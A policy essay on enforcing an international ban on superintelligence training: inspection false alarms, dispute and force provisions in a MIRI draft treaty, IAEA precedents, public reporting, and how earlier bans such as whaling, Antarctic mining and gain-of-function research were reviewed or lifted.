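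All of this depends on the two tests' errors being unrelated. An artificial load that makes the power meter pulse will also warm the building, so a temperature sensor would wrongly confirm the false alarm. If one in ten false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second test, the share of confirmed alarms that are real falls from 89% to 43%. If half do, it falls to 14%. A disguise that hides a real breach from one sensor may also hide it from a similar one. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the training code or the technicians' accounts of the night.

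### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the draft, a government opens a dispute by notifying the government it suspects, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Scher and colleagues halved that because AI changes so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

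If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can take it to the council and request a challenge inspection. The council can ask the inspectorate to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The article sets no deadline for the council's own decision.

Ten thousand H100s can finish a run at the prohibition threshold in 28 hours, before the accused government has to acknowledge the complaint. By the end of the fifth day, they could have finished four such runs. Another article provides a quicker safeguard. When the inspectorate judges that its methods can't give sufficient assurance about what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. The inspectorate could use this power while a dispute is open, unless a council member vetoed it.

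How readily inspectors should shut down a site after a first alarm depends on the false-alarm rate. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, switching off 10,000 of them for five days costs $2.4 million. Doing that for 120 false alarms a year would cost almost $290 million. If inspectors waited for a good second test, they would wrongly shut down about one site a year.

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include military force. This range is useful because most breaches will probably be minor. An owner who forgot to declare a small run might get an extra inspector for a year.

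The council can reach such a finding only by consensus, so neither the United States nor China can be found in breach unless it agrees. Each government can still reach its own conclusion, because the inspectorate must give both everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. This protects each government from a cover-up, but officials in Washington and Beijing would also receive a stream of mostly false alarms about each other. The inspectorate could reduce the danger of officials mistaking these for real breaches by noting with each reading how often similar ones have had innocent explanations.

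### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA separates the technical work from the political decision. Its inspectors and Director General report the facts, its 35-country Board of Governors votes on whether they amount to non-compliance, and the UN Security Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force. In practice, stronger evidence has not reliably led governments to act faster.

In Iraq, the five permanent members of the Security Council acted within weeks. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council sent inspectors to look for weapons programmes. According to the IAEA, Iraqi staff removed material from a site after the chief inspector had ordered nothing to be moved, and photographs suggested that the material was related to uranium enrichment. By the end of their second inspection, the inspectors had concluded that Iraq was running an undeclared enrichment programme. On 18 July, two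 weeks after a high-level delegation left Iraq, the five jointly submitted the draft resolution *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) to the IAEA Board. The evidence was strong, but it also mattered that Iraq had just lost a war and that none of the five wanted to protect it.

In 1993, North Korea kept inspectors out of two sites that might have explained inconsistencies that suggested undeclared plutonium, according to an IAEA fact sheet. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The Independent warned that this might simply show how little pressure other countries could apply. In May, the UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution that urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

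The Board took longer over Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes more than three years of investigation before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. A later dispute concerned traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. In a May 2025 report, the Director General concluded that three of these places had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises that the same report found "no credible indications" that such a programme was still going on. People who wanted to put pressure on Iran and people who wanted to negotiate could therefore both quote the report in support of their position.

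On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with the investigation. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), put off the report to the Security Council that the IAEA's Statute requires. The sponsors called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

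The Board repeated its finding in June 2026 and again postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the original finding, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). China and Russia voted against both the original finding and the September resolution, but could not block them because the Board decides by majority. The MIRI draft's consensus rule would have let China block either one.

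Negotiators of an AI treaty could limit the damage from a veto by letting the Director-General issue technical findings without the council's consent. They could also make refusing access for more than a set number of days a breach in itself, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the site contained. The council would still decide on the response, but by a fixed date, and a government with a veto could still block its own punishment.

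### Whether a treaty should authorise force

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any member government act on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty. The government may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy the chips by military action, even if the target has not joined the treaty.

The article allows such action only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, governments should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

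A government doesn't need a council finding before it attacks. If Beijing vetoed a finding against itself, Washington could still bomb a Chinese data centre, claim that the treaty allowed it, and then veto any criticism in the council's review.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments already attack weapons programmes without a treaty's permission. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges in 2010, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to cooperate with UN inspectors. They think stating the threat of attack openly would make it a better deterrent, and that written rules could prevent some abuse. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence would kill everyone, because sanctions can take years to work and a training run may take weeks.

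The drafters rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not obviously an armed attack. A promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe when the country under attack has nuclear weapons, so the threat would be credible mainly against weaker countries.

False alarms make the clause more dangerous. Under the draft's presumption about unauthorised training, a secret run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the resulting model was weaker than models anyone can download. A government that wanted an excuse could also point to a sensor reading that had only an 8% chance of being right.

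Force can also end inspection at the sites that matter most, as it has in Iran. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and in November 2026 they still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They have never inspected the Isfahan plant. A year after the strikes, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) noted that the IAEA could not verify what had happened to 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

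Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). Western governments and the IAEA reject that legal argument. Iran was already obstructing inspectors before the strikes, but the attacks gave it a reason to refuse more inspections. By June 2026, it still allowed inspections only at the Bushehr power station, according to the UK government. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* described the agency's assessment as much the same after three more months of war in 2026.

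Rebuilding a data centre in secret would be harder than hiding a few hundred kilograms of uranium, so bombing one could stop a training run in progress. Bombing would achieve much less once the run had finished, because a 200-gigabyte model fits on a portable drive. The attacker would need to know which stage the run had reached, but the inspectors, who are best placed to find out, would have to leave before the attack.

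The limits in Article XII are therefore easier to defend than the permission to attack. Negotiators could keep the public statement, the ban on wider war aims and the conditions for stopping, and also require a technical finding before any attack. That would slow the response somewhat in a real emergency, but it would make it harder for a faulty power meter to lead to war.

### What the IAEA publishes and how it words its conclusions

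Once a year, the IAEA's Director General sends the Board a Safeguards Implementation Report on inspections in every country. The public gets only the overall statement of conclusions, a background section and a summary, and even these can be released only with the governments' consent. In *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), Australia's delegate formally asked the Board to release them.

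The statement uses standard phrases, which depend on what inspectors were allowed to check. The table shows the IAEA's summary of its conclusions for 2024.

| States | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards plus an additional protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards plus an additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
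| Full safeguards only | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |
| The five recognised nuclear powers | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or was withdrawn as the agreements allow |
| States with an outdated agreement for small quantities | 15 | None |

A conclusion about "declared" material covers whether a country's declarations are correct, while a conclusion about "all" material also covers whether they are complete. The agency will not conclude that a country has nothing hidden unless the country has an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The lack of a conclusion for the 15 states in the last row is not an accusation. They have little or no nuclear material, but their old agreements give inspectors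 too few rights to support a conclusion.

For 2025, the agency could not draw a conclusion about the material it could not verify in Iran. It also withheld the broadest conclusion for Ukraine, where the war keeps inspectors from some material. But it found nothing there to suggest a weapons risk, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026).

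Reports on individual countries are confidential unless the Board releases them, but journalists often see them first. Reuters described the November 2026 report on Iran on the day it was written. This secrecy fails to keep the contents from the public and lets whoever leaks a report choose which parts people hear about.

Published reports may not give much detail either. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), which analyses the IAEA's reports, complained that the June 2026 report gave less information about the location of Iran's enriched uranium than the Director General had given in interviews. The agency does let accused governments respond. It circulated Iran's rebuttal of the May 2025 findings, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), to all member states.

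### A yearly public report on the ban

The MIRI draft provides for less public disclosure. Article XIII lets the inspectorate share details of its tests on AI models with governments or the public if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but it requires no regular report. Scher and colleagues don't require their inspectorate to publish detailed reports, though they point out that confidentiality rules have not stopped the IAEA from doing so.

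Under the extinction test, people trying to judge whether the ban was too strict would also see only the alarming results. The Director-General would have a good reason to publish results showing that a model was unexpectedly dangerous, but if a hundred models turned out to be harmless, it would be hard to argue that telling people reduced the risk of extinction.

A yearly report could give a fuller picture without revealing much that would help a cheat or a competitor.

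| Subject | What the inspectorate could publish | What it could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Declared sites, visits and refusals of access in each country | Plans for future visits |
| Chips | Share of registered chips verified, and the size of loss the checks would probably catch | Serial numbers and the rate of checks at each site |
| Anomalies | Number opened, explained and still open, and the age of the oldest | Names of sites before a finding, and of informants |
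| Trials of the methods | Share of deliberately hidden test runs that inspectors caught | Disguises that still work |
| Limits | Every change, the reason for it and any veto | The training techniques that made it necessary |
| Dissents | Objections from inspectors and accused governments | Classified evidence |

One entry might read: "Inspectors verified 96% of the country's registered chips. They investigated 131 anomalies and explained 126. The other five are still under investigation, the oldest after seven months." The report could also copy the IAEA's distinction between declared material and all material. Inspectors might conclude that a country's declared chips had stayed within the limits long before they could conclude that it had no undeclared chips.

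Publishing the average rate of chip checks could deter cheats, but publishing the rate for each site would show them where to steal chips. Announcing that the training limit has fallen tenfold reveals that somebody has found a much more efficient method, and some researchers may go looking for it. The inspectorate has to announce the change anyway, because owners need to know the limit.

Military sites are the hardest to report on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that basic facts such as a computing site's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. The public report could instead give a single total for a country's military chips and state how many of them inspectors could not check.

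### Outside reviewers and the cost of secrecy

People outside the inspectorate also need a way to tell whether the report is true. The IAEA has had a Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation for 50 years, but governments contribute experts to it, so it isn't fully independent of them. For an AI ban, national academies in countries without a council seat could nominate computer scientists and statisticians to review the report, and groups that already test AI models, such as METR, could supply others. These reviewers would need security clearance, and their pay should not depend on either council member.

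The reviewers could audit closed cases, for example by choosing ten of the year's explained anomalies at random and reading the complete files. If inspectors had wrongly accepted the owner's explanation in one case out of five, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the sample included at least one such case. The reviewers would then publish their verdict and state whether redactions had hidden anything important, as METR may do in its work on Anthropic.

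They should examine the methods too, because inspectors who have spent years on a method are not the best people to judge it, and because specialists disagree about what works. The UN board reports that estimates for verification hardware built into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

The case for secrecy is that disclosure can help cheats, expose informants and embarrass governments into leaving the treaty. Early reports would probably also produce headlines about a hundred suspected breaches, nearly all of them innocent. The inspectorate could soften the effect of those headlines by publishing in advance how many false alarms it expects.

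But secrecy would make the ban harder to trust. Researchers would lose their work, chip owners some control of their property, and everyone else the benefits of better AI. If the inspectorate publishes nothing and announces no breaches, these people can't tell whether nobody cheated, inspectors missed a breach, or Washington or Beijing vetoed the finding. Governments outside the council would have much the same problem, since the draft guarantees unfiltered information only to the United States and China. And if the Director-General ever had to warn the world about a secret project, an inspectorate that had never published anything would have no record of accuracy to support the warning.

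## What happened when earlier bans came up for review

If governments banned large training runs, some people would eventually ask them to lift or relax the ban. Governments, scientists and voters have faced similar requests about bans on whaling, Antarctic mining, genetic engineering, embryo research, abortion and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The rules for reopening these bans varied widely, as did the results.

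### Commercial whaling

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to cut all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The clause, quoted in California Coastal Commission (2010), required the IWC to keep the ban under review using "the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess the ban's effect on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

Any member can propose a change, and a Scientific Committee of up to 200 whale biologists supplies the evidence. But changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). A simple majority can pass only a resolution, which is not binding.

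The 1990 deadline passed without a new limit. That July the IWC adopted the *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990), which only replaced old dates with new ones, and it did the same in 1998. The clause required governments to assess and consider, but it had no rule for what to do if they disagreed, so the limits stayed at zero.

Disagreements among members did more than gaps in the science to keep the ban on commercial whaling in place. By 1994, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) had accepted its scientists' method for calculating how many whales a stock could safely lose. It has never used the method to set a catch, because members could not agree on how to inspect whaling ships. Many governments had also come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, so proof that a stock had recovered would not have changed their votes.

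In 2006, supporters of whaling won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaigners' press release on Scoop. They would have needed 49 of those 65 votes to lift the ban. Four years later, a group of governments negotiated for seven or eight months without reaching consensus, and the chair and vice-chair wrote a compromise text themselves, according to the International Whaling Commission (2010). Members did not adopt the text.

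The latest attempt came in Hobart, Tasmania, in autumn 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Its supporters dropped it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

The countries that most wanted to hunt whales avoided the ban. The whaling convention lets a government escape a new rule by objecting to it in time, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the ban. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway and Russia did not, so the ban doesn't bind them, according to the treaty record *Amendments To The Schedule*. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, though it stopped hunting in the Southern Ocean. Japan, Norway and Iceland were all still hunting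 whales commercially in 2024. IWC members voted by 37 to 12 that year to support the moratorium, but Norway voted against, Iceland abstained and Japan no longer had a vote, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

### Mining in Antarctica

In 1988, after six years of negotiation, governments agreed on a treaty that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict controls. It needed the support of every country with a territorial claim there. Australia and France refused to join, so the treaty never took effect. Governments instead signed the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), which came into force in 1998 and forbids all mineral activity except scientific research.

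Until 2048, the Antarctic mining ban can be lifted only if every Consultative Party (a country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty) agrees. After that, any one of them can demand a review conference. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* points out that the ban does not expire in 2048 and that governments do not have to review it then, although many people believe one or the other.

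A conference could adopt an amendment by a majority of the Protocol's members, as long as the majority included three-quarters of the 26 countries that had votes in 1991. The amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of the current voting countries had ratified it, including all 26 original ones, so any of the 26 could block it.

Article 25 of the Protocol also keeps the mining ban in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. A conference therefore could not abolish the ban first and write the rules later. But the article does not require a scientific finding, so governments could decide that mining was acceptable on whatever evidence they chose.

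The United States insisted on an exit clause. If a conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any country can give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. A country that wanted to mine could therefore leave and do so despite another country's veto, but it would have to wait until 2048, win the vote at the conference and then wait at least five more years.

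Nobody has tested these rules, and in 2016 the parties reaffirmed their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The promise has been easy to keep so far because no company was mining in Antarctica when governments signed the Protocol.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. No law backed the request. The group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

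About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work on recombinant DNA could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. No formal rule set the evidence or majority needed to end the moratorium, which had lasted seven months. The people who ended it came largely from the field whose researchers wanted to do the experiments. In June 1976, NIH published guidelines based on the same approach.

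That summer, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reopened the question. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the research, and the city council held two hearings before overflow audiences. At the second, in July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up an advisory board of residents.

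The board's members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. None had experience in biology research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. They agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under safety rules adapted from the NIH guidelines.

Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked to extend the ban by another 90 days and got 30. In February 1977, the council made the board's proposals law. The city's rules were stricter than NIH's. Universities had to put laboratory technicians as well as scientists on their safety committees, and people who did the work had to take safety training.

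The episode lasted about seven months, as long as the scientists' own moratorium. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, still opposed the research on the night the board reported. But the laboratories opened, and NIH loosened its guidelines over the following years as experiments did not reveal the feared dangers.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law forbids research on a human embryo more than 14 days after fertilisation or once the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks where the body will start to form. A government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. Warnock wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, because "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*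 (2026).

For decades, the limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Researchers now can, and they have to destroy embryos because of the law rather than technical limits, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*. Supporters of extending the limit say that studying the third and fourth weeks could help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders.

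The law sets no date for a review and no standard of evidence for changing the limit. Parliament can change it at any time by an ordinary majority. So far, most of the push for change has come from scientists and regulators. In 2023, the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the Dutch limit to 28 days. The UK's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, proposed the same extension in late 2024, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The regulator considered two objections. Some people oppose all embryo research, and others think scientists should learn more about the first 14 days before asking for another 14.

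In one small public consultation, 70 people spent 15 hours on activities that included meeting scientists, ethicists and people who had donated embryos. Most supported some change to the 14-day limit, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*. The exercise was part of a programme that funds research on early human development, so a sceptic could reasonably ask for a consultation with a more neutral sponsor. The Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, began its own review in early 2025 and included a citizens' summit. The limit was still 14 days when the council briefed Parliament in June 2026.

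### Abortion in Ireland

In 1983, Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution by about two to one. It recognised "the right to life of the unborn" and gave it equal weight with the mother's. In 1992, voters added that the amendment did not limit the freedom to travel abroad or to obtain information about abortion services there, but the ban on abortion in Ireland remained.

Only parliament can propose a change to the Irish constitution, and a majority of voters must then approve it. Politicians avoided the question for years. In 2016, parliament referred it to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected members of the public, chaired by a judge. The assembly heard doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners over five weekends, though there was no rule on what evidence would justify a change.

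The assembly voted separately on whether to keep the ban and what should replace it. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, members first voted on whether to keep the clause in full, and a majority in favour would have ended the voting. 87% voted against keeping it. On the next ballot, 56% preferred replacing or amending the clause over simply deleting it, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*. Members then voted 51 to 38 to let parliament make the law on abortion.

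The Citizens' Assembly's report was not binding. A committee of both houses of parliament reviewed it and voted 15 to 3, with two abstentions, to accept that the clause should not stay in full, according to The Irish Times' *Eighth Amendment committee accepts Citizens' Assembly vote*. In May 2018, about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the clause. The new text provides only that "provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy", as quoted in The Catholic Register's *Voters in Ireland pave way for abortion on demand*.

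The ban had stood for 35 years, but the review took only 18 months, from the assembly's first weekend on abortion to the referendum. The government had published an outline of the new law before the vote, so voters knew roughly what would replace the ban. Parliament passed the law that December.

### Gain-of-function research

A gain-of-function experiment gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most are harmless, but two teams alarmed other scientists by showing that a few mutations could let a deadly bird flu spread through the air between mammals. In 2012, flu researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work.

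In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Accidents at federal laboratories prompted the decision, although none involved such an experiment. Under the published terms (U.S. Government, 2014), officials would weigh the risks and benefits of the experiments and compare them with safer ways of learning the same things. The pause would end only when the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in less than a year.

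The US funding pause on certain gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel, led the review. The board held six public meetings, attended two workshops run by the National Academies and received a 1,000-page assessment from an outside contractor. In May 2016, it voted unanimously for a system of extra review, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). The board found that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review, and that some experiments should probably never take place.

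At the same meeting, one of the contractor's staff told the board that many researchers had stopped work because they didn't know whether the pause covered it. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, feared that the pause had put young scientists off the field and urged the government to end it quickly. Officials took another 19 months to write the rules. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the health department published its system for reviewing proposals, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

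Scientists who had lost funding were relieved. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported others' doubts on the same day. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had criticised the research, thought one of the new tests was too easy to pass. Researchers had to show that no safer method would answer their question, but they could choose a question that only a dangerous experiment could answer. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University wanted to see the new reviews working before the pause ended.

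The settlement lasted a little over seven years, including the COVID-19 pandemic. The government then wrote a stricter policy, due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order that called for a new suspension of funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a replacement policy within 120 days. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a replacement.

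The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent panel. The suspension continues until agencies have published guidance and set up their review bodies, which should happen by mid-January 2027. White House officials must review the policy at least every four years. The policy does not forbid privately funded work, and doing so would require new legislation.

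The argument has continued. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease specialists said the new restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

### Who held the initiative

| Ban | Who pressed for a review | Who decides | New rules needed first? | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
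| Whaling | Whaling countries and their allies | IWC members, by three-quarters | Not formally | No change in 40 years |
| Antarctic mining | Nobody yet | Unanimity until 2048, then the conference and ratification rules | Yes | None so far |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The scientists who had called for the moratorium | Scientists, with no formal rule | No, but they agreed on precautions at the same meeting | 7 months |
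| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | City council | City council, by majority | No, but the council passed them together | 7 months |
| Embryo research in the UK | Scientists and the regulator | Parliament, by majority | No | Under way |
| Abortion in Ireland | Parliament, through a citizens' assembly | Voters, by majority | No, but the government published an outline | 18 months |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Federal government | Federal officials | Yes | 38 months |

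People restricted by a ban have the strongest reason to ask for a review and usually know the subject best. At Asilomar, they also had the power to decide, and they finished the review quickly. Whaling countries could put proposals to a vote but could not win the three-quarters majority they needed, so they spent decades making the same request.

Members of the public were no more cautious than experts. The Cambridge board, the Irish assembly and most of the 70 people in the British embryo exercise favoured relaxing the rules, usually with conditions. This is weak evidence about other subjects, because organisers tend to consult the public when a change is already under discussion. But it counts against the fear that ordinary people will always vote to keep a ban on something they find alarming.

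The form of the question mattered a great deal, whoever started the review. The Cambridge board could say yes with conditions, and the Irish assembly could reject the old clause before choosing a replacement. Voters at the referendum had a single choice, but they had already been given an outline of the law that would follow. The whaling commission never separated its questions so clearly, so a government that thought some whale stocks could support hunting might still vote no because it distrusted the inspections.

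### Whether replacement rules came first

If a government requires new rules before it lifts a ban, the activity is never left unregulated, but officials can prolong the ban just by working slowly. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three times as long as planned, even though the advisory board had voted unanimously for a replacement after 19 months. The same thing happened after 2025, when the White House missed its own deadline and the suspension continued.

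The whaling ban had a similar problem, although no formal rule required governments to agree on inspections before lifting it. Governments that would not vote for whaling without inspections could keep the ban by not agreeing to any inspection scheme. Under such an arrangement, anyone who prefers the ban has little reason to compromise, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are negotiating honestly.

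Written rules don't prove that a system works. In 2017, Inglesby complained that officials published the new review system and ended the pause on the same day. They could have put some proposals through the system first and published the results. The recombinant DNA guidelines came closer to a trial, because laboratories began with strict precautions, which NIH relaxed as it learned more.

### Whether people accepted the result

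The Irish and Cambridge decisions have lasted best. In both places, people with no professional stake studied the question at length, and then elected politicians or voters decided. Opponents could still object to the result, but they could hardly say that the people who stood to gain had decided it among themselves.

An open process did not settle the gain-of-function dispute. The review from 2014 to 2016 was among the most thorough of the six, with public meetings, formal risk estimates and a separate study of the ethics. But officials made the final decision without a vote in Congress, so a later president could reverse it with an order. The pandemic also changed many people's view of the risk, so even a law might not have lasted.

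The whaling ban has survived because changing it requires a large majority, which lets a small group of governments block any change. The same rule has driven unhappy members away. It is not clear that lowering the required majority would have helped. With a simple majority, the International Whaling Commission might have allowed whaling in 2006 by one vote and banned it again a year or two later.

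These are only a few cases, and they differ in many ways besides procedure. Ireland, for example, had changed socially since 1983, and a referendum in 1990 might have gone the other way after an equally good debate, so the citizens' assembly should not get all the credit for the result.

### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

Most of these decisions could be reversed if they turned out to be mistaken. If whaling resumed and stocks fell, the IWC could set catch limits back to zero, and the whales would slowly recover. Cambridge could have closed the laboratories again, and Parliament could go back to 14 days if it regretted choosing 28. This made it reasonable to decide by narrow majorities and on incomplete evidence.

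If the people who want to ban superintelligence are right about loss of control, a mistaken decision to allow it could leave nobody able to restore the ban. Even a less disastrous mistake might be permanent, because governments can't recall a model that people have already copied.

Gain-of-function research is the closest of the six on this point. An escaped virus could kill millions of people before anyone restored the pause, and nobody can withdraw a published recipe for making one. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the advisory board, still worried about publication when the pause ended in 2017. But even after a terrible pandemic, people could probably still hold another review, as Americans did after COVID-19.

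Evidence is also harder to get for AI. Biologists can count whales while the whaling ban is in force. Scientists studying recombinant DNA could use weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and learn something about the next experiment from a safe result. Tests on weaker AI models may reveal little about a system more capable than the people testing it, and the AI ban would forbid building the stronger system to find out.

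A single country outside an AI ban can also do more harm than one outside the whaling ban. Norway's objection lets it kill some whales, but whales elsewhere still benefit from other countries' restraint. A country that left an AI ban and built an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger the countries that had stayed in. A procedure that keeps the rules strict but drives unhappy members out, as the IWC's did, would therefore be much more dangerous for AI.

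The comparison also fails in a way that favours lifting a ban. If superintelligence could be made safe and would cure serious diseases, some people would die while the ban stayed in place, and lifting it later would not reverse those deaths. But governments that have kept a ban too long can still lift it.

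## Designing a slow, public process for reopening the ban

Because lifting a ban on superintelligence might be irreversible, governments have good reason to reopen the question slowly. Reopening means formally asking whether to lift or relax the ban itself, a bigger step than the routine threshold changes that the MIRI draft leaves to its inspectorate. The groups that want a ban have said much more about starting one than about ending it, so negotiators would have to work out most of the procedure themselves.

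### What the proposals say about ending a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, as Hardin quotes it, holds that the prohibition should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not require anyone to lift the ban once both conditions hold, and it does not specify how broad the consensus must be or which public must agree.

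Scher and colleagues suggest more conditions, starting with alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers should have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should also have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Leaders could add further conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment or for stopping a few people from gaining too much power.

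These conditions come from the paper's discussion and are not in Article XIV of the draft treaty, which covers revisions. The Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, so at first the United States and China could together end the ban, whatever the evidence. Other member governments may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. The drafters say in their notes that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", which is hard to reconcile with letting the council amend the treaty alone.

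Article XIV also provides for a review conference every three years, with all members invited. The conference would assess whether the treaty was achieving its purposes, which is a different question from whether it is still needed. The article gives the conference no vote on amendments.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes the strictest test. It would allow training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if somebody could guarantee their safety. Even then, it would insist on strong democratic control, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would never allow the training. Engineers do not guarantee that a bridge or an aircraft will never fail, so this test, if read literally, would probably make the ban permanent.

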